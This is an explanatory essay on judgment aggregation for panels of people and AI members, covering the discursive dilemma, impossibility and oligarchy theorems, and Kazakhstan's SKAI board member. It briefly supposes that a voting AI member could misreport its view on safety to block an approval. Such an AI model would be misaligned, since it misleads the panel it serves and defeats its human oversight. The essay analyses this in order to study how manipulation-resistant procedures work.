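# Combining human and AI judgments in one panel: consistency, manipulation and human authority

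## How a panel of people and AI systems can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into a single set of judgments. Courts with several judges, juries, expert committees and company boards all face this task. Under majority voting, the usual method, even a group of careful people may accept two statements and reject a third that follows from them. Lawyers, philosophers and economists developed the theory of this problem for groups of people. A few decision-making bodies have since given a seat to an AI system and announced that its vote counts. The theory applies to them too, because it depends only on the members' answers and how the group combines them. In what follows, a *panel* is the body that decides, and an *AI member* is an AI system whose judgments the panel's voting rule counts.

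### The board of Samruk-Kazyna

One such panel is the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The Fund controls many of the country's largest oil and gas, uranium, rail, power and telecommunications companies. President Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026 (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). The government is the sole shareholder and elects the directors. An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), introduced it as a digital independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008.

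According to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), the board had six members just before SKAI joined. SKAI became the seventh, and an official of the presidential administration became the eighth in December. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as one of eight members in August 2026. On a board of seven, SKAI's vote decides the result whenever the other six members split evenly. A member is *pivotal* when changing its vote alone, with the other votes fixed, would change the result.

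Very little is public about how SKAI votes. The fullest record is Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. The board decides by simple majority, and SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. The chapter lists the subjects of the year's decisions, including bond issues, acquisitions and the budget, but not how each member voted. SKAI is not on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, which examine matters before the board votes.

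According to the government's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the system reported that the Fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge over nine months. The account mentions no vote by SKAI. It says SKAI can generate "recommendations and decisions" on each agenda item, whereas the annual report mentions AI only as a source of analysis and recommendations. An outsider therefore cannot tell how SKAI's output becomes a yes or no vote, or whether SKAI has ever voted against the human majority. SKAI's instructions are not public either. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write its prompts and that the wording would remain a kind of corporate secret.

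The legal standing of the vote is also doubtful. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to serve as directors. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the Fund cited a special statute under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision covers only who elects the directors, not who is eligible, and that the general company law still applies to anything the special statute doesn't address. He worries that someone could challenge a board decision in court because SKAI took part in it, though he does not call the appointment unlawful. He recommends that investors obtain written assurances against that risk.

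Ospanov also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in absentia, since directors may not delegate their functions, and whether the ballot would count towards the quorum. The board met in person five times in 2025 and held its other sixteen meetings by absentee vote, so at least one of the six meetings in which SKAI took part must have been held by absentee vote. The Fund has not explained who completed the ballot.

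Even SKAI's title varies from document to document. According to Ospanov, the notice of its election called it an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of the sustainability report for 2025, lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI simply as a member. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a 2026 draft listing document of the national railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The pilot's future is uncertain. In November 2026 the authorities detained the Fund's chief executive, who also sat on the board, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina reports that on 1 December the president gave the government a month to propose reforms of the Fund.

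### Advising, voting and deciding alone

When SKAI recited procurement figures to the board, it was doing the work of an adviser, which does not require a vote. An AI system *advises* when it supplies information or recommendations and the voting rule counts only the human members. For example, Aiden Insight, an AI observer on the board of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company, follows the discussion and offers analysis but has no vote. It can influence a decision only through the judgments of the people who listen to it.

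An AI system *votes* when the rule counts its judgments alongside those of the other members. SKAI votes if the Fund's announcement describes the practice correctly. Fergana News reports an earlier case from 2014, in which the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investment decisions.

A panel can also let an AI system *decide alone on one question*. It might adopt the system's answer on whether a product is safe, even if the human members disagree and outnumber it seven to one, and put everything else to a vote. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a broader grant of power, which they call the authority strategy. In its full form, the group adopts one member's judgments on every question. In a milder form, that member steps in only when the others' votes have produced a contradiction. List and Pettit had human authorities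 in mind, such as company directors, but their definition does not require the authority to be a person.

Saying that an AI "participates in decisions" doesn't specify which of these roles it has, and one system can have several at once. The contradiction described next concerns an AI that votes.

### Five members and one device

Suppose that four people and one AI member must decide whether to approve a medical device. The case is invented. The panel considers three propositions:

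- *a*: the device is effective.
- *b*: the device is safe.
- *c*: the panel should approve the device.

Before anyone votes, all five agree that *c* holds if and only if *a* and *b* both hold. They then answer as follows.

| Member | *a*: effective? | *b*: safe? | *c*: approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | yes | yes | yes |
| H2 | yes | yes | yes |
| H3 | yes | no | no |
| H4 | no | no | no |
| AI | no | yes | no |
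| **Majority** | **yes (3–2)** | **yes (3–2)** | **no (3–2)** |

The *agenda* is the set of propositions put to the panel, each together with its negation. Writing ¬ for "not", the agenda in this table is {*a*, ¬*a*, *b*, ¬*b*, *c*, ¬*c*}. Propositions *a* and *b* are the *premises*, or reasons, and *c* is the *conclusion* they settle. The statement "*c* if and only if *a* and *b*" is the *connection rule*. One member's answers to everything on the agenda form a *judgment set*; H3's is {*a*, ¬*b*, ¬*c*}. The list of all five judgment sets is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes each profile and returns the panel's judgments. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives several others, including a dictatorship, which always copies the same member's judgment set.

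A judgment here is a yes or no answer. If the AI member calculates a 70% probability that the device is safe, it still has to choose yes or no before the rule can count its answer.

Each member's answers in the table are consistent. Three yes-or-no questions can be answered in eight ways, and the connection rule permits four of them (yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no). Each member has given one of these four. H3 thinks the device works but is dangerous, the AI member thinks it is harmless but useless, and H4 thinks it is both dangerous and useless, so all three oppose approval. All five members have also reported what they believe, although under some voting procedures the AI member could block approval by misreporting its view on safety.

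The panel's answers, yes-yes-no, are not one of the four permitted combinations, and no member holds this combination of views. The panel found the device effective and safe but declined to approve it, after agreeing that an effective and safe device deserves approval.

The contradiction arises because different majorities accept the two premises. H1, H2 and H3 accept *a*, while H1, H2 and the AI member accept *b*. Members vote for the conclusion only if they accept both premises, so it gets just two votes, from H1 and H2. Two majorities of three on a five-member panel must share at least one member (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), but the conclusion needs three votes to pass. If four members had accepted each premise, at least three would have accepted both (4 + 4 − 5 = 3), and approval would have passed. So this panel can contradict itself in this way only when at least one premise passes by three votes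 to two.

Without the AI member, the four people accept *a* by 3 to 1 and split evenly on both *b* and *c*. The AI member breaks the tie on safety (*b*) in the device's favour and the tie on approval (*c*) against it, which produces the contradiction. Any of the other three permitted judgment sets would have given a consistent result. If the AI member had answered yes-yes-yes, the panel would have approved the device. If it had answered yes-no-no or no-no-no, the panel would have found the device unsafe and refused it. A fifth human with the AI member's actual answers would have produced the same contradiction.

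The majority can contradict itself even when the profile is not unusual. If each of five members picks one of the four permitted judgment sets at random, all equally likely, the majority contradicts itself in 150 of the 1,024 possible profiles, or about 15%. With three members, it does so in 6 of 64, or about 9%. This case is artificial because real members look at the same evidence and influence one another, so the rate on a real panel could be much lower or higher.

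### From courts to groups in general

The device panel is a larger version of a puzzle that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in the law. Beginning in 1986, they examined how a court with several judges should decide a case that depends on more than one issue. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge accepts both points, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds no contract but thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached one. The judges accept each point by two to one, but they also vote two to one against liability.

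Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. List notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. The legal scholars were troubled that two respectable ways of running the court lead to opposite verdicts. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on the issues and derive the verdict from them, and the defendant loses. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on the verdict, and the defendant wins. Likewise, the device panel would approve the device by the first procedure and refuse it by the second.

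In 2001 Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts, arguing that it can arise in any group that reasons together from shared considerations. One of his examples, which List and Pettit repeat, concerns employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do so if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss of pay bearable. If there are three employees and each doubts a different one of these points, the group accepts every point by two votes to one, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice. The group's findings on the premises therefore support a decision that none of its members wants, whereas in the device case two of the five members wanted the approval that the panel's findings supported.

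Pettit called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, and List and Pettit formalized it in 2002. They focused less on the clash between two procedures and more on the majority judgments themselves, which can be inconsistent even when every individual's judgments are consistent. They also proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting, since every aggregation rule that meets a few seemingly modest conditions runs into it for at least one combination of individual judgments. A group can either let its members' votes settle each question separately and risk an irrational set of judgments, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

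Real members are rarely as consistent as the five in the table. List and Pettit concede this and point out that it makes their result stronger, because if perfectly consistent members can produce a contradiction, less consistent ones will hardly do better. In a mixed panel, it is therefore worthwhile to check each member's answers for consistency, including the AI member's, but the panel can still contradict itself, since all five ballots in the device case would pass the check.

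List adds that the problem can arise without legal doctrine or an agenda divided into premises and conclusions. A government might vote on whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can, and whether it should spend more on health care. Here the ministers vote on the link between the other two propositions, whereas the members of the device panel had agreed on their connection rule beforehand and still contradicted themselves as a group. Suppose a third of the ministers accept all three propositions. Another third accept that a deficit is affordable but reject the link and the spending. The rest accept the link but think a deficit is unaffordable and oppose the spending. Majorities then hold that a deficit is affordable and that the government should spend more on health care if it is, but a majority also opposes the spending.

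### What a contradictory verdict costs

The manufacturer will want to know why the panel refused the device, but the panel cannot truthfully give a reason. It cannot cite ineffectiveness or danger, because it found the device both effective and safe, each by three votes to two. Each of the three members who opposed approval had a reason, but a majority of the panel rejected each of those reasons. On appeal, the manufacturer would need only the panel's own findings and connection rule to show that the device should have passed.

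Such a contradiction is a problem for many panels because they have to justify their decisions. List and Pettit point to bodies that an outside authority has charged with deciding on stated grounds, such as promotions committees, trustees bound by a donor's instructions and public agencies with a fixed brief. These bodies have to show that their decisions follow from those grounds. Other groups, such as political parties and churches, have no such mandate but still need consistent reasons because they answer to their members and the public. A panel can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the outcome, but it then has no collective reasons to give the manufacturer.

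The contradiction can also affect later decisions. Suppose that a year later the same panel considers a new version of the device with an identical safety design. Supporters can cite the finding that the original was safe, while opponents can cite the refusal and argue that, under the connection rule, the panel must have found something wrong with the original. Both sides would be citing the record accurately. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of statements entails every statement, so a panel that treats all its past judgments as binding is committed to every conclusion.

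A panel can contradict itself even if it never votes on linked questions on the same day. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When the party votes in September on whether to reduce spending elsewhere, the majority's answer may well conflict with those promises. The Samruk-Kazyna board considered 79 issues at 21 meetings in 2025, including a five-year action plan, a budget, bond issues and acquisitions, which can constrain one another in the same way. The published record does not show whether any of its decisions conflict. If some do, the conflict may now matter more than it once did, because the material SKAI analyses includes the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI could then base a recommendation or vote on one board decision while another, equally valid, contradicts it.

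## Testing whether the questions can produce a contradiction

A panel can check before it votes whether majority voting could produce a contradiction. The answer depends only on the questions and how they are connected, not on who the members are.

The test checks for *minimal inconsistent sets*. A set of propositions is minimal inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. In the device case, {*a*, *b*, ¬*c*} is such a set. The connection rule forbids the panel to find the device effective and safe and then refuse it, but any two of these judgments are consistent. The set {¬*a*, ¬*b*, *c*} is also inconsistent, but it is not minimal, because ¬*a* and *c* are inconsistent even without ¬*b*.

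### The procedure

1. Write each question as a yes-or-no proposition and add its negation.
2. Write down every connection that the panel treats as fixed, such as a legal test or a spending limit.
3. List all combinations of answers and mark the ones that the connections forbid.
4. In each forbidden combination, delete answers one at a time for as long as the rest still clash. The remainder is a minimal inconsistent set. Try every order of deletion, because one combination can contain several such sets.
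5. Add the pair formed by each proposition and its own negation, and note the size of the largest set.

If no minimal inconsistent set has more than two propositions, majority voting on a panel with an odd number of members always gives a consistent verdict. If some minimal inconsistent set has three or more, at least one profile produces a contradiction. Nehring and Puppe proved this, and Endriss (2016) gives a short proof in *Judgment Aggregation*.

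On the device agenda, the connection rule forbids four of the eight combinations. Removing any answer from yes-yes-no makes it consistent, so all three answers stay, giving {*a*, *b*, ¬*c*}. No-yes-yes shrinks to {¬*a*, *c*}, and yes-no-yes shrinks to {¬*b*, *c*}. No-no-yes shrinks to either pair, depending on the order of deletion. The largest of these sets has three members, so the agenda fails the test.

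If every minimal inconsistent set is a pair, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction. Any inconsistent set of propositions accepted by the majority would have to contain two that cannot both be true, each accepted by more than half the members. Two majorities always share at least one member, so someone would have accepted both propositions, which is impossible because each member's answers are consistent.

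With a larger set, a profile that fails is easy to construct. Three groups of nearly equal size each reject a different proposition from the set and accept the rest. Every member is consistent, because removing any proposition from a minimal inconsistent set makes it consistent, yet a majority accepts every proposition in the set. On the device panel, two members could answer no-yes-no to *a*, *b* and *c*, two could answer yes-no-no, and one could answer yes-yes-yes. The panel would then accept *a* and *b* by three votes to two and reject *c* by four to one.

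Here is the result of the test for six small agendas.

| Questions | Connection | A largest minimal inconsistent set | Majority voting, odd panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the device effective? Is it safe? Approve it? | Approve if and only if effective and safe | effective, safe, do not approve | can fail |
| The same three | Approve only if effective and safe | approve, not safe | always consistent |
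| Fund project *x*? *y*? *z*? | Money for two projects | *x*, *y*, *z* | can fail |
| The same three | Money for one project | *x*, *y* | always consistent |
| Is the failure rate below 1%? 5%? 10%? | A rate below one limit is below every higher limit | below 1%, not below 5% | always consistent |
| Is bid *x* better than *y*? *y* than *z*? *x* than *z*? | The answers must form a ranking | *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, not *x* over *z* | can fail |

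The two funding agendas differ only in the amount of money available. If there is money for two projects and each of the three directors supports a different pair, all three projects pass by two votes to one and the board overspends. If there is money for only one project, the board can never overspend by majority vote, although it may fund nothing.

The first two rows differ only in the connection rule. Dietrich and List (2009), in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*, point out that a court's yes-yes-no verdict is consistent if the premises are necessary but not sufficient for liability. The device panel could likewise avoid contradiction by adopting the weaker rule "approve only if effective and safe". It could then consistently refuse an effective and safe device, but the manufacturer would still want to know why. Suppose the panel also votes on the missing reason, say affordability,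 and approves exactly the devices that are effective, safe and affordable. The agenda then has a minimal inconsistent set of four propositions, and majority voting can again produce a contradiction.

A panel with an even number of members can tie, and counting ties as "no" can produce a contradiction. Suppose eight investigators know that an accident was due to a hardware fault, a software fault or both. Four blame only the hardware and four blame only the software. Both questions tie, so the panel finds no fault in either. This contradicts what all eight know, even though the largest minimal inconsistent set is a pair. Giving one fixed member a casting vote on every question solves this problem, because any two winning groups then have a member in common.

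The procedure is quick for a short agenda. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations of answers and twenty have about a million, which a computer can easily check. The panel can also test unrelated groups of questions separately. Long agendas with complicated connections probably have no general shortcut. Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved in 2012 that deciding whether every minimal inconsistent set has at most two members is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ. Endriss notes that this class contains NP and that most researchers believe it is strictly larger. The result concerns the worst case, and many real agendas will be far easier.

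### Why another voting rule may not help

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no aggregation rule can satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together if the agenda contains two logically independent propositions and their conjunction. The device case has such an agenda, because the connection rule makes *c* equivalent to the conjunction of *a* and *b*. If a panel with such an agenda fails the test, any rule it adopts in place of majority voting will violate at least one of these four conditions.

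*Universal domain* means that the rule returns a result whenever each member's answers are consistent (free of contradiction) and complete (covering every question), even if the members disagree widely. *Collective rationality* means that the panel's own answers are always consistent and complete.

*Anonymity* means that the panel's result never changes when two members swap judgment sets. If H4 and the AI member swapped theirs, the result would stay the same.

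*Systematicity* requires both independence and neutrality. *Independence* means that the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. The votes on safety, for example, cannot affect the panel's finding on effectiveness. *Neutrality* means that the same pattern of support has the same effect for every proposition. If the votes of H1, H2 and the AI member are enough to accept *b*, they are also enough to accept *a* or ¬*c*.

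Majority voting on an odd panel satisfies all of these conditions except the consistency part of collective rationality. The ballots in the device case show that no rule for five members satisfies them all. Three members accept *a*, three accept *b* and three accept ¬*c*. Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat propositions with equal numbers of supporters alike, so it accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, the panel contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires the panel to accept ¬*a*, ¬*b* and *c*, which is also a contradiction. Endriss uses the same construction for every odd panel of three or more. With an even panel, a single proposition is enough to cause the failure, because it and its negation can have equal support.

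Independence is the most disputed of these conditions. According to List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, critics such as Chapman and Mongin object that it ignores the connections between propositions, which are the source of the problem. One argument for independence, explained by Mongin (2018) in *Judgment Aggregation*, is that it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the panel's judgment on one question by adding or withdrawing others. Independence also helps protect a panel against members who misreport their judgments.

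### Giving human and AI votes different weights

Anonymity requires the rule to treat the AI member exactly like a human member, and many panels would refuse to do that anyway. Unequal treatment does not necessarily remove the contradiction, however. If each human vote on the device panel counts double, the panel accepts *a* by six to three, accepts *b* by five to four and rejects *c* by five to four, which is the same contradiction as before. Larger human weights make no difference, because the AI member still breaks the humans' ties on *b* and *c*. The result is also the same if the AI member votes only when the humans tie.

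Other unequal rules fail as well. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that if a rule satisfies all of List and Pettit's conditions except anonymity, it must be a dictatorship. A panel of three, H1, H2 and the AI member, voting on the device agenda can illustrate the reasoning. A group of members is a *winning coalition* for a proposition if the panel accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members accept it.

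1. By independence, the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it. By neutrality, the same coalitions win for every proposition, so there is a single list of winning coalitions.
2. When the members of a coalition accept *a*, everyone else accepts ¬*a*. The panel must accept exactly one of the two. So of any coalition and the group of remaining members, exactly one wins.
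3. If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. Suppose that {H1, H2} and {H1, AI} both win. Let H1 answer yes-yes-yes, H2 yes-no-no and the AI member no-yes-no. The panel accepts *a* and *b*, so it must accept *c*, which only H1 accepts. Therefore {H1} wins. The same construction works for any two winning coalitions.
4. The empty coalition does not win. If it did, the full panel would lose, by step 2. When all three members answered yes-no-no, the panel would then reject *a* and accept *b* and *c*, which the connection rule forbids.
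5. The three pairs of members cannot all win. If they did, {H1, H2} and {H1, AI} would have the overlap {H1}, which would win. But {H1} and {H2, AI} have no member in common, so the empty coalition would win too. At least one pair therefore loses, and by step 2 the member outside that pair wins alone.
6. Suppose this member is the AI. A coalition without the AI cannot win, because its overlap with {AI} is empty. By step 2, every coalition that includes the AI does win. The panel therefore always copies the AI member's answers.

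The dictator could also be H1 or H2, in which case the AI member's vote would never count. Endriss adds the assumption of monotonicity and proves the same result for any number of members and every agenda with a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

A panel might instead divide the questions among its experts. Suppose a clinician alone decides whether the device is effective, the AI member alone decides whether it is safe, and the panel derives *c* from their answers. The panel can never contradict itself, but it can overrule a unanimous vote. If the clinician thinks the device is effective but unsafe, the AI member thinks it is safe but ineffective, and everyone else thinks it is neither effective nor safe, the panel approves a device that every member wants to refuse. List and Puppe describe a general theorem by Dietrich and List. For a large class of agendas, if at least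 two members or subgroups each have the right to settle a question, the rule cannot always respect unanimous judgments.

### Path-connected agendas

The dictatorship result in this proof depends on neutrality as well as independence, and a panel may have good reasons to reject neutrality. For example, it might want a higher threshold for declaring a device safe than for declaring it unsafe. Rejecting neutrality may allow the panel to avoid dictatorship, depending on how tightly the questions are connected.

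A proposition *p* *conditionally entails* another proposition *q* if accepting *p* together with some other propositions on the agenda forces acceptance of *q*. Those other propositions must be consistent with *p* and also with ¬*q*. In the device case, *a* conditionally entails *c* because anyone who accepts both *a* and *b* must accept *c*. In terms of the test, *p* conditionally entails *q* when both *p* and ¬*q* belong to some minimal inconsistent set other than a pair consisting of a proposition and its negation. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, negations included.

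Nehring and Puppe proved that, on a path-connected agenda, any rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence, monotonicity and unanimity preservation is a dictatorship. *Monotonicity* means that extra support for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection. *Unanimity preservation* means that the panel accepts any proposition that all its members accept. The theorem does not assume anonymity or neutrality. They also proved that every agenda that is not path-connected allows at least one non-dictatorial rule that meets the same conditions.

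Dokow and Holzman, and independently Dietrich and List, showed that the result holds without monotonicity if the agenda also has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. Most agendas of interest meet this condition. An exception is the agenda "laboratory 1 found a defect", "laboratory 2 found a defect" and "the two laboratories agree". A panel with an odd number of members can answer these questions consistently by accepting a proposition exactly when an odd number of members accept it. No sensible panel would use this rule, because one more vote in favour can defeat a proposition.

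Path-connected agendas arise in ordinary decisions. Ranking three bids is one example, and for rankings without ties the theorem becomes a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about preferences. Another is choosing a shortlist from three candidates when at least one must be included but not all three can be. This has the same structure as the problem Kasher and Rubinstein studied in 1997, in which people decide which of them belong to a social group. A committee that votes on each candidate separately therefore needs a dictator to satisfy all the conditions, and reducing the weight of an AI member's vote will not change that.

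A small change in a connection rule can also make an agenda path-connected. Suppose a panel approves a device if and only if it meets at least two of three criteria. If the panel approves the device but finds that it fails the first criterion, the panel must also find that the device meets the second. Chains therefore run in both directions between "yes" and "no" answers, and the agenda is path-connected.

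The original device agenda, by contrast, is not path-connected when the connection rule is fixed, as Dietrich and List state for agendas of this form. Its minimal inconsistent sets, apart from each proposition with its own negation, are {*a*, *b*, ¬*c*}, {¬*a*, *c*} and {¬*b*, *c*}. A step from a "no" to a "yes" would require a set with two negations, and none of these has two, so chains can lead from "yes" to "no" but not back.

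This changes if the panel also votes on the connection rule. Mongin shows that the corresponding court agenda becomes path-connected when the judges vote on the legal doctrine as well as the facts. He models the doctrine as the plain statement that *c* is true exactly when *a* and *b* are both true. A judge who denies *a* and *c* cannot reject this statement, because it is true whenever *a* and *c* are both false.

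Dietrich and List consider this a poor model of rejecting a legal doctrine. A judge may find the defendant not liable and still deny that the doctrine is binding. If "no" to the rule means only that the rule is not binding, that answer is compatible with any answers to the other questions. No chain can then lead from that "no" to anything else, so the agenda is not path-connected. A panel that intends to vote on its own connection rule therefore needs to settle what rejecting the rule would mean.

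Asking what *must* or *may* be true, rather than what is true, does not always remove the problem. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, build an agenda from a single factual proposition by repeatedly adding "necessarily", and interpret it using a set of possible situations arranged in a cycle. For suitable cycles, a rule that preserves unanimity and treats each proposition and its negation symmetrically must be a dictatorship. Few panels will vote on whether something is necessarily necessary, so the result matters more for theory than for panel design.

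### Unanimity and the power of veto

Because the device agenda is not path-connected, it allows a rule that satisfies independence and has no dictator. Under this rule, the panel answers "yes" to a question if all members do, and "no" otherwise. The rule is complete, since every question gets an answer. It is also consistent, since all members accept *c* exactly when they all accept both *a* and *b*, and so the panel approves a device exactly when it finds the device effective and safe. The rule is monotonic, preserves unanimity and treats all members alike.

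This rule avoids List and Pettit's theorem by violating neutrality, since one "no" overrides four "yes" votes but one "yes" never overrides four "no" votes. The three-member proof fails at step 2 for the same reason. If H1 accepts *a* and the other two reject it, neither {H1} nor {H2, AI} has enough votes to secure a "yes".

The unanimity rule makes approval much harder. With the original ballots, the device panel would answer no-no-no and refuse the device, although three of its five members think it effective and three think it safe. The panel could honestly tell the manufacturer only that its members had not unanimously agreed that the device was safe, not that it had found the device dangerous. If members picked permitted judgment sets at random, the unanimity rule would approve the device in 1 of the 1,024 profiles, compared with 106 under a majority vote on *c* alone.

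The default answer must also suit the connection rule. Suppose the device panel used "yes" as its default and answered "no" only when all members did. If three members answered yes-no-no and two answered no-yes-no, the panel would find the device effective and safe but unanimously refuse it. A default of "yes" works when either of two reasons is enough for the conclusion, as in "recall the device if and only if it is ineffective or unsafe". When approval requires at least two of three criteria, neither default works. Three members could each find that the device meets a different pair of criteria, so all would vote to approve it, but no criterion would have unanimous support or opposition.

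The unanimity rule is one of a family of rules called *oligarchies*. An oligarchy has a fixed group of members, the oligarchs, and a default answer to each question. The panel departs from the default only if all the oligarchs agree, so each oligarch has a veto, and the other members have no influence. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one oligarch, while under the unanimity rule every member is an oligarch.

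*Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) covers agendas on which the premises completely determine the conclusion, as in the device case. On these agendas, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence, monotonicity and unanimity preservation is an oligarchy. Some of these agendas allow only dictatorships.

Winning coalitions show why this is true of the device agenda. Suppose that a coalition can secure a "yes" on *a*. If only its members accept *a* and everyone accepts *b*, then only its members accept *c*, and the panel must accept *c* too. So the coalition can also secure a "yes" on *c*. Conversely, any coalition that can secure a "yes" on *c* can secure one on *a* and *b*, because *c* entails both. The same coalitions therefore win for all three propositions, and the overlap of any two of them also wins, as in step 3 of the earlier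 proof. The overlap of all the winning coalitions is therefore the smallest winning coalition. A "yes" requires all of its members and, by monotonicity, nobody else.

Five members can form 31 non-empty coalitions, so exactly 31 rules for the device panel satisfy these conditions. In 15 of them, the AI member is not an oligarch and its vote never counts. In another 15, it shares veto power with at least one human, and in the last it is the dictator. None of these rules gives the AI member some influence but less than a veto. Whether an AI system should hold a veto is a matter of human authority, but a panel that wants to give its vote intermediate weight will have to drop one of the conditions. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, considers independence the most promising one to relax.

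Leaving some questions unanswered does not avoid oligarchy either, if the panel must still accept everything that follows from what it has accepted. Gärdenfors proved the first theorem of this kind in 2006, for logically rich agendas. Dietrich and List, and Dokow and Holzman, then extended it. List and Puppe summarize the common finding that where complete answers would require a dictator, allowing the panel to leave questions open leads to an oligarchy without default answers. The panel then accepts only the propositions on which all the oligarchs agree. The device panel would refuse the device and make no finding about its effectiveness or safety if H3, H4 and the AI member were the oligarchs, and it would decide nothing if all five members were.

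## Choosing between a vote on the reasons and a vote on the outcome

A panel that does not want every member to hold a veto has to give up something else. The *premise-based procedure* gives up independence, because the votes on effectiveness and safety decide whether the panel approves the device. If the panel uses the *conclusion-based procedure* instead, it makes no finding on effectiveness or safety, so it gives up completeness.

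### The two procedures

The premise-based procedure works as follows:

1. The panel fixes the premises and the connection rule.
2. Each member votes yes or no on each premise.
3. The panel accepts the premises that a majority accepts and rejects the others.
4. The panel applies the connection rule to these findings. Nobody votes on the conclusion.

The conclusion-based procedure moves the reasoning into the members' heads:

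1. The panel fixes the connection rule.
2. Each member judges the premises privately and applies the rule to them.
3. Each member votes yes or no on the conclusion.
4. The panel adopts the majority's answer and records no judgment on the premises.

With the original ballots, the device panel approves under the premise-based procedure and refuses under the conclusion-based one. The AI member is pivotal under both. Under the premise-based procedure, its sincere "yes" on safety helps produce an approval it opposes, so it has an incentive to misreport its judgment. Dietrich and List (2007) showed that the conclusion-based procedure is less open to such manipulation.

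List notes that the premise-based procedure always gives consistent judgments if the premises are logically independent of one another. If the premises also settle every other question on the agenda, the judgments are complete too. Effectiveness and safety meet both conditions.

When approval requires every premise, a panel that would approve by voting on the conclusion would also approve by voting on the premises, because a majority that votes to approve also accepts each premise. If five members pick permitted judgment sets at random, the panel approves in 256 of the 1,024 profiles by the premise-based procedure and in 106 by the conclusion-based one. Majority voting on all three questions produces a contradiction in exactly the 150 profiles where the two procedures disagree. The relation reverses when any one reason is enough, as in "recall the device if and only if it is ineffective or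 unsafe", so the panel then recalls more devices by voting on the conclusion.

List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, studied how often the two procedures should disagree. For two premises and random judgment sets, the share of profiles on which they disagree approaches 25% as the panel grows. If one instead treats every possible probability distribution over the judgment sets as equally likely, the expected share approaches 12.5%. The corresponding figures for the best-known voting paradox, in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, are about 8.8% and 6.25%.

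The two votes can also be almost certain to disagree. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) considers a group whose members all have the same probability of accepting each of two premises, independently of one another. If that probability is between 0.5 and about 0.71, a large group will almost surely accept both premises and reject the conclusion, because each member has a more than 50% chance of accepting each premise but a less than 50% chance of accepting both. The votes almost never disagree if most members are likely to reject the same premise. A panel can therefore learn something about its risk of disagreement from past votes.

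### Public reasons and private reasons

Pettit argues for voting on the premises by holding groups to a standard that people already apply to one another. Someone who makes a decision should be able to give reasons for it, and those reasons should fit with that person's other decisions. Pettit calls meeting this standard as a group the "collectivization of reason". On this view, a majority for an outcome is not enough, because it might come from a passing mood or have no reasoned justification. Pettit and the legal scholar Bruce Chapman also stress that propositions differ in status. If some are reasons for others, a panel that settles the reasons first is following the right order and loses nothing of value by not counting votes on the conclusion.

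Pettit's other argument, as Bovens and Rabinowicz explain it in *Democracy and Argument*, is that a vote on the premises gives them official standing and makes them public, so citizens can contest a decision by attacking its grounds. A competitor who objects to the approval of the device knows that the panel relied on a finding of safety and can bring evidence against that finding.

The opposing argument draws on Cass Sunstein's idea of *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein was writing about judicial decisions, and elsewhere he defends public deliberation in politics. List extends the idea to all collective decisions. Once a group agrees on an action, a vote on the reasons may be unnecessary, and it may fail or give offence. For example, atheists and believers can both vote to protect a natural habitat, but declaring the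 habitat sacred would drive some supporters away.

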